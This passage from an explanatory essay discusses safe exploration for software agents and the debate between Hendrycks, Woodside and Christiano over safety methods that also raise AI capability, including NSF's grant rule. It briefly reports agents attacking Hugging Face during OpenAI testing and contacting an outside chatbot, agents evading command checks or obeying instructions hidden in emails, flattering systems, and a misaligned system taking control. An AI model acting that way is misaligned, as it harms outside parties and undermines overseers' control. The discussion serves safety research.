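All the experiments above involve robots, vehicles, simulated bodies or characters on a grid. Language models that act through software tools also explore during reinforcement learning, but the assumptions behind the strongest guarantees don't carry over easily to them. For example, the rule for expanding safe areas requires similar actions to have similar effects, but a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one space from one that deletes everything on the disk.

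Recent incidents at OpenAI show the need for such methods. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 describes an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, and in September OpenAI said it had stopped a training run after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. A safety score for the finished model would not reflect such harm, because it occurs during training or testing.

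Shields and cautious policies look easier than certified safe sets to adapt to software agents. A software agent can often simply stop and ask a person, and a program outside the model can block a command before it runs. The designer still has to specify which commands are harmful and make sure the agent can't get around the check. An agent rewarded for completing a task may find a gap by trial and error.

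## Deciding what to do when a safety method also raises capability

Some methods make a system both safer and more capable. PixMix improved anomaly detection along with ImageNet accuracy, and SOOPER roughly doubled a race car's return while keeping it within its safety limit. Safety researchers disagree about whether to avoid such capability gains, tolerate them or pursue them.

### The case for avoiding capability gains

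Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks's co-author on the 2022 posts, want safety researchers to make improvements that ordinary AI progress would not bring, because capability research is already crowded and has mixed effects on safety. Hendrycks and Woodside also worry that a growing safety field could simply bring superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) sooner.

If safety research ever became impossible without raising capability, they say there would be more reason to accept that side effect. But they think it is easy to avoid in over a dozen research areas.

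When a goal mixes safety with capability, Hendrycks and Woodside suggest splitting it. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (stating the right level of confidence) and honesty (saying what one believes). Suppose a bridge can carry 8 tonnes. A model that believes the limit is 10 tonnes and says so is honest but inaccurate, while a model that believes the limit is 8 tonnes but says 10 is dishonest. Teaching models more about bridges helps with the first error, but that is capability work. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that safety researchers work on the second.

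Hendrycks and Woodside apply the same reasoning to human preferences. People prefer answers from smarter models, so a model trained on their ratings also learns to do its tasks better. They recommend teaching models about ethical considerations such as wellbeing and promises instead, because these contain less information about how to do other tasks. This advice looks weaker since Ren and colleagues found that scores on the ETHICS benchmark closely follow capability. The correlation suggests that models gain much of the moral knowledge the benchmark measures through ordinary progress, though it doesn't show that ethics training makes them more capable.

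### Christiano's objection

In January 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman criticised the habit of treating capability and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as separate. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said, "They're almost the same thing," and added that progress on each had helped the other.

In the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, two people argue in detail about capabilities externalities. They appear to be Hendrycks and Paul Christiano, who led an OpenAI team that trained language models on human feedback. Another commenter credits one of them with early work on human feedback, and the other repeats passages from Hendrycks's 2022 posts.

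If Altman is claiming that faster capability progress makes AI safer, Christiano disagrees. He cares about how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability. A very capable system may understand that people don't want it to harm them, but reaching that level sooner wouldn't help, because the weaker systems before it could not have caused a catastrophe.

But he also thinks that avoiding all safety work that raises capability would be a bad idea, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He suggests judging a project by

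safety progress − X × acceleration of AI progress,

where X is how much safety progress a unit of acceleration cancels out. He would prefer a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capability to one with 1 unit of safety and none of capability. By his formula the projects score 10 − X and 1, so the larger one is better whenever X is below 9.

Christiano guesses that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. A 1% speedup would make something ten years away arrive about five weeks early. He calls this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

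Hendrycks accepts that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but he doesn't trust people to calculate it. Researchers are uncertain, their employers are competing, and many have a financial interest in more capable models. Suppose X is 5 and a project would bring 3 units of safety and 1 of capability, for a score of −2. A researcher who overestimates the safety benefit threefold will score it at +4 and go ahead. Hendrycks therefore wants researchers to aim for minimal capability gains and to show with measurements that they have succeeded.

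Such a rule prevents this mistake but also rules out Christiano's ten-to-one project. Christiano asked for rough calculations to justify so much emphasis on externalities and said he had not seen any reasonable ones. Neither of them estimated X.

Hendrycks and Christiano agree on more than the argument suggests. Christiano also opposes building larger models sooner to study their safety problems, since researchers can do that work once the models exist anyway. Both also rely on the large amount of existing capability research. Hendrycks concludes that a safety researcher has little to add to it, Christiano concludes that an accidental contribution does little harm, and both can be right. They disagree mainly about how much valuable safety work a strict rule would exclude. The rule would exclude fairly little work on anomaly detection, because many detectors leave the classifier unchanged,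 but it could exclude much more of the work on safe exploration.

### Whether commercial value counts as capability

Christiano's strongest example is reliability. Companies hold back many AI products because the systems make mistakes, so he argues that any robustness work that helps in practice makes products more valuable. Honesty research has the same effect, since confident false statements also keep companies from releasing products.

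Hendrycks replies that he means general capability, not value. In computer vision he would measure ImageNet accuracy, because it predicts performance on many other tasks. Adversarial training lowers that accuracy. If it ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he says, capability researchers would rush to work on it and safety researchers should move to something else. He also says he can't name a leading model whose gain in accuracy came from interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

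A safety method can make a product more valuable without raising general capability. Suppose a company can't sell a customer service agent because it obeys instructions hidden in emails. A filter that stops these attacks would make the agent more valuable, even if its scores on reasoning and knowledge tests stayed the same.

It is harder to apply when the safety method teaches the agent to follow its user's instructions more reliably. Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes following clear instructions, helpfulness, informativeness, reasoning and planning. Customers pay for these qualities, so the same improvement counts as both commercial value and capability.

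Even where the distinction is clear, commercial value can speed up AI progress indirectly, because a company that sells more can buy more chips and train larger models. Hendrycks calls this effect very small compared with direct work on capability, but his main example suggests otherwise. He says that an OpenAI alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, made ChatGPT arrive much earlier, and that ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into the field. InstructGPT may have been a capability gain by his definition, but most of the harm he describes comes from competition and investment.

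His better argument against trying to avoid every commercial effect is that even talking about the dangers of AI draws attention to it and may attract investment. Nobody should stop discussing the dangers for that reason. This is a good objection to banning all such effects, though researchers could still weigh the larger ones. Researchers can therefore test whether a method raises general capability, but passing the test doesn't show that the method leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged.

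### Human feedback and the argument that others would do it anyway

InstructGPT used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argues that researchers need to build a basic solution before they can study where it fails, and that more ambitious proposals use the same techniques. One such proposal would have two AI systems debate a question so that a human judge can spot errors. He thinks RLHF had little commercial effect at first because training on good example answers worked nearly as well. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

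One commenter estimated that ChatGPT brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into capability research, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano, who was judging his own work, replied that the chat format and easy public access mattered more, and that people would soon have noticed how good language models had become anyway. Nobody can rerun those years without RLHF, so both views remain guesses.

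He adds that holding a technique back can create an overhang, a gap between what existing systems could do and what people have got them to do. Progress would be slower at first, then speed up abruptly when someone closed the gap. He expects the most useful safety work to happen with systems close to the dangerous level, so an earlier delay helps less than it seems to.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects both the overhang argument and the argument that others would soon do the same work. It argues that the harm is much greater than it appears, and that a plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capability. Another critic said that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm.

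This dilemma leaves out timing. If safety researchers develop a technique a year before anyone else would have, companies can use it a year earlier, but researchers can also start studying its failures a year earlier. The work does more good than harm if the extra year of study helps safety more than the year of faster progress hurts it. That depends on whether the study needs the technique and on how quickly companies adopt it.

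*Request*, a forum post that calls on people to stop advancing AI capabilities, is addressed to those who advance them for their own sake and exempts those who do so as a regrettable side effect of alignment research. Researchers can apply this test of purpose to themselves fairly easily, but a funder would find it hard to verify their motives, and other people can use published code whatever its authors intended.

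### Advancing the capabilities that safety research needs

Some researchers want to raise certain capabilities on purpose. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* gives an early argument for this: as systems approach human level, researchers will see how problems such as deception arise in practice, and capability researchers will then have their own reasons to care about alignment.

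More recent proposals are narrower. Greenblatt and Stastny, two AI safety researchers, want AI systems to be able to take over safety research before reaching more dangerous levels of capability, because they think it is safer to hand this work to less capable systems. They want to improve the skills the work needs while speeding up general progress as little as possible, though they accept that some acceleration may be unavoidable.

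Wei Dai, another researcher, suggests improving AI systems' strategic judgement. A system with better judgement might recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai warns that a misaligned system could use the same skill to take control. Researchers on a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, plan to improve how language models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as those in philosophy.

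A critic of these proposals doubts that anyone can improve such skills in isolation, because poor judgement on messy questions also holds back ordinary AI research. Asking a model to think step by step seemed a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. Some safety work, such as winning support for a pause or building technology to verify how companies use their chips, also needs time more than better AI, and faster AI progress leaves less time for it.

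The critic also expects a lack of trust, more than a lack of skill, to prevent people from handing safety research to AI. A system that flatters or misleads its users would be a poor choice for the job even if it excelled at philosophy. Working directly on such faults would be at least as useful and usually carry less risk. The critic is not certain of this and says examples of narrow skills improving alone would be persuasive.

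Researchers could look for such examples with the same comparison they use for safety methods, applying the technique to a fixed model and then testing the model on philosophy, programming and machine learning research. If all three improved by similar amounts, the technique would not be narrow. If only philosophy improved, the proposal would look better, although someone might still adapt the technique to other skills.

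### The US National Science Foundation's rule

A funder has to turn these arguments into a rule that reviewers can apply. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a grant programme with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It offered $20 million over two years, in about nine grants a year of up to $1.5 million each. The programme ruled out work that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

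*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the programme, says this clause excludes research with high capabilities externalities. The clause is weaker than that because it covers only the source of a safety gain, not the method's other effects.

Suppose each extra point of accuracy usually brings 0.8 points of anomaly detection, and two projects each raise accuracy by 5 points. Accuracy then accounts for 4 points of each project's improvement in detection. If one project improves detection by 5 points, most of its safety gain comes from accuracy, so the clause excludes it. If the other improves detection by 12 points, only a third of its gain comes from accuracy, so the clause allows it, even though both projects have the same capabilities externality.

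A commenter on the announcement similarly argued that the clause might allow tools for understanding models even if they helped capability research more than safety. NSF also invited some work on performance, including methods that improve it by directly changing a system's internal logic. Every proposal had to describe the system's components, its rationale, a safety plan and a validation plan, but NSF did not ask applicants to measure changes in general capability in any of these sections.

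The weaker rule is easier to apply because a reviewer can judge from a proposal, before there are any results, whether the method would work mainly by raising accuracy. Enforcing a ban on externalities would also require predicting how much capability will rise, and possibly who will use the method later. A funder who wanted a stricter rule could keep NSF's clause and also require grant holders to report how the method compares with a control on named capability tests. They would then explain any rise above an agreed limit and how much of the safety gain it accounts for.

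The programme also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, including adversarial training for image classifiers. Yet a classifier's ordinary accuracy predicts very little of the robustness that adversarial training provides. A programme's scope is therefore a poor guide to which safety methods are separate from capability.

NSF later announced $10.9 million in grants to 11 projects under the programme. ExecutiveGov mentions two that use reinforcement learning, so the rule did not exclude methods that help agents learn to act.

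### Where the rules disagree

Three possible rules for judging a safety method are:

- **No capability rise:** general capability must stay the same or fall.
- **Better balance:** the safety gain must exceed X × the rise in capability.
- **Gain beyond the default trend:** the safety gain must exceed slope × the rise in capability, where the slope comes from ordinary models.

The "better balance" rule adapts Christiano's formula and, for simplicity, treats a rise in one model's capability as a stand-in for faster AI progress. This works poorly if the model is far behind the best ones, since making it more capable may not speed up progress. The balance and trend rules have the same form, but researchers can measure the slope in the trend rule, whereas X in the balance rule is a judgement about how harmful capability is.

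An outside prompt classifier blocks harmful requests without changing the model it guards, so it passes the "no capability rise" rule. It also passes the balance rule, unless wider use of the model counts as a serious downside. It passes the trend rule if the guarded model is compared with the same model unguarded. But if a company improves its classifier only by building it from a more capable language model, the improvement may be no larger than expected from the trend among classifiers.

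Large-scale pretraining can improve anomaly detection, but it fails the "no capability rise" rule. Suppose it raises accuracy by 8 points and detection by 10. The balance rule allows this if X is 1 (10 − 8 = 2) but not if X is 2 (10 − 16 = −6). The trend rule also allows it if the slope is 0.8, because the accuracy gain predicts only 6.4 of the 10 detection points. But if the trend comes from other pretrained models and has a slope of 1.25, the accuracy gain predicts all 10 points, so detection improves no more than expected.

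Even a gain above the trend might not justify paying for the pretraining, because developers will do it anyway. Hendrycks and Woodside think detection needs more than higher accuracy, since their trend for ImageNet classifiers would reach an AUROC of only about 88% at perfect accuracy. A safety researcher could instead build a better detector on top of a model that someone else has already pretrained, which would pass all three rules.

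**Safe exploration** can make it possible to train a robot in the real world. Suppose a cautious robot has a return of 50 and never exceeds its safety limit, and safe exploration raises the return to 100 without any violations. Safety has not changed, so the method fails the "no capability rise" rule, and the balance rule for any X above zero. It can still pass the trend rule. If ordinary agents lose 0.1 points of safety for each extra point of return, the trend predicts a loss of 5 points when return rises by 50. The robot's safety did not fall, so it is 5 points safer than predicted.

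The result changes if the developer would otherwise have trained the robot without safeguards. In that case, safe exploration prevents violations, and it satisfies all three rules if the final return is no higher than unsafe training would have achieved.

It is also unclear whether a robot's return on one task counts as general capability. Hendrycks and Woodside exclude specialised skills from general capability but include sequential decision making. Driving a toy car around three tyres is specialised, but a method that made real-world training practical for many kinds of robot would not be.

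| Method and comparison | No capability rise | Better balance | Gain beyond trend | NSF's clause on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside classifier, against no classifier | Passes | Passes, unless wider use counts heavily | Passes | Passes, though NSF excluded defences against adversaries separately |
| Pretraining, against a less capable model | Fails | Depends on X | Depends on which models set the trend | Fails if accuracy brings most of the gain |
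| Safe exploration, against keeping the cautious policy | Fails | Fails | Can pass | Unclear, as there is no safety gain to explain |
| Safe exploration, against unsafe training | Passes if return is no higher | Passes if return is no higher | Passes if return is no higher | Passes |

For safe exploration, the choice of comparison matters more than the choice of rule, so a developer should say what would have happened without the method. They should also give some evidence, such as whether the company was already training robots without safeguards.

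When a method does raise capability, researchers can report the value of X at which it would fail the balance rule. In the pretraining example, that value is 10/8, or 1.25. Readers who think one point of capability does more harm than 1.25 points of detection can undo would reject the method, while others could accept it.
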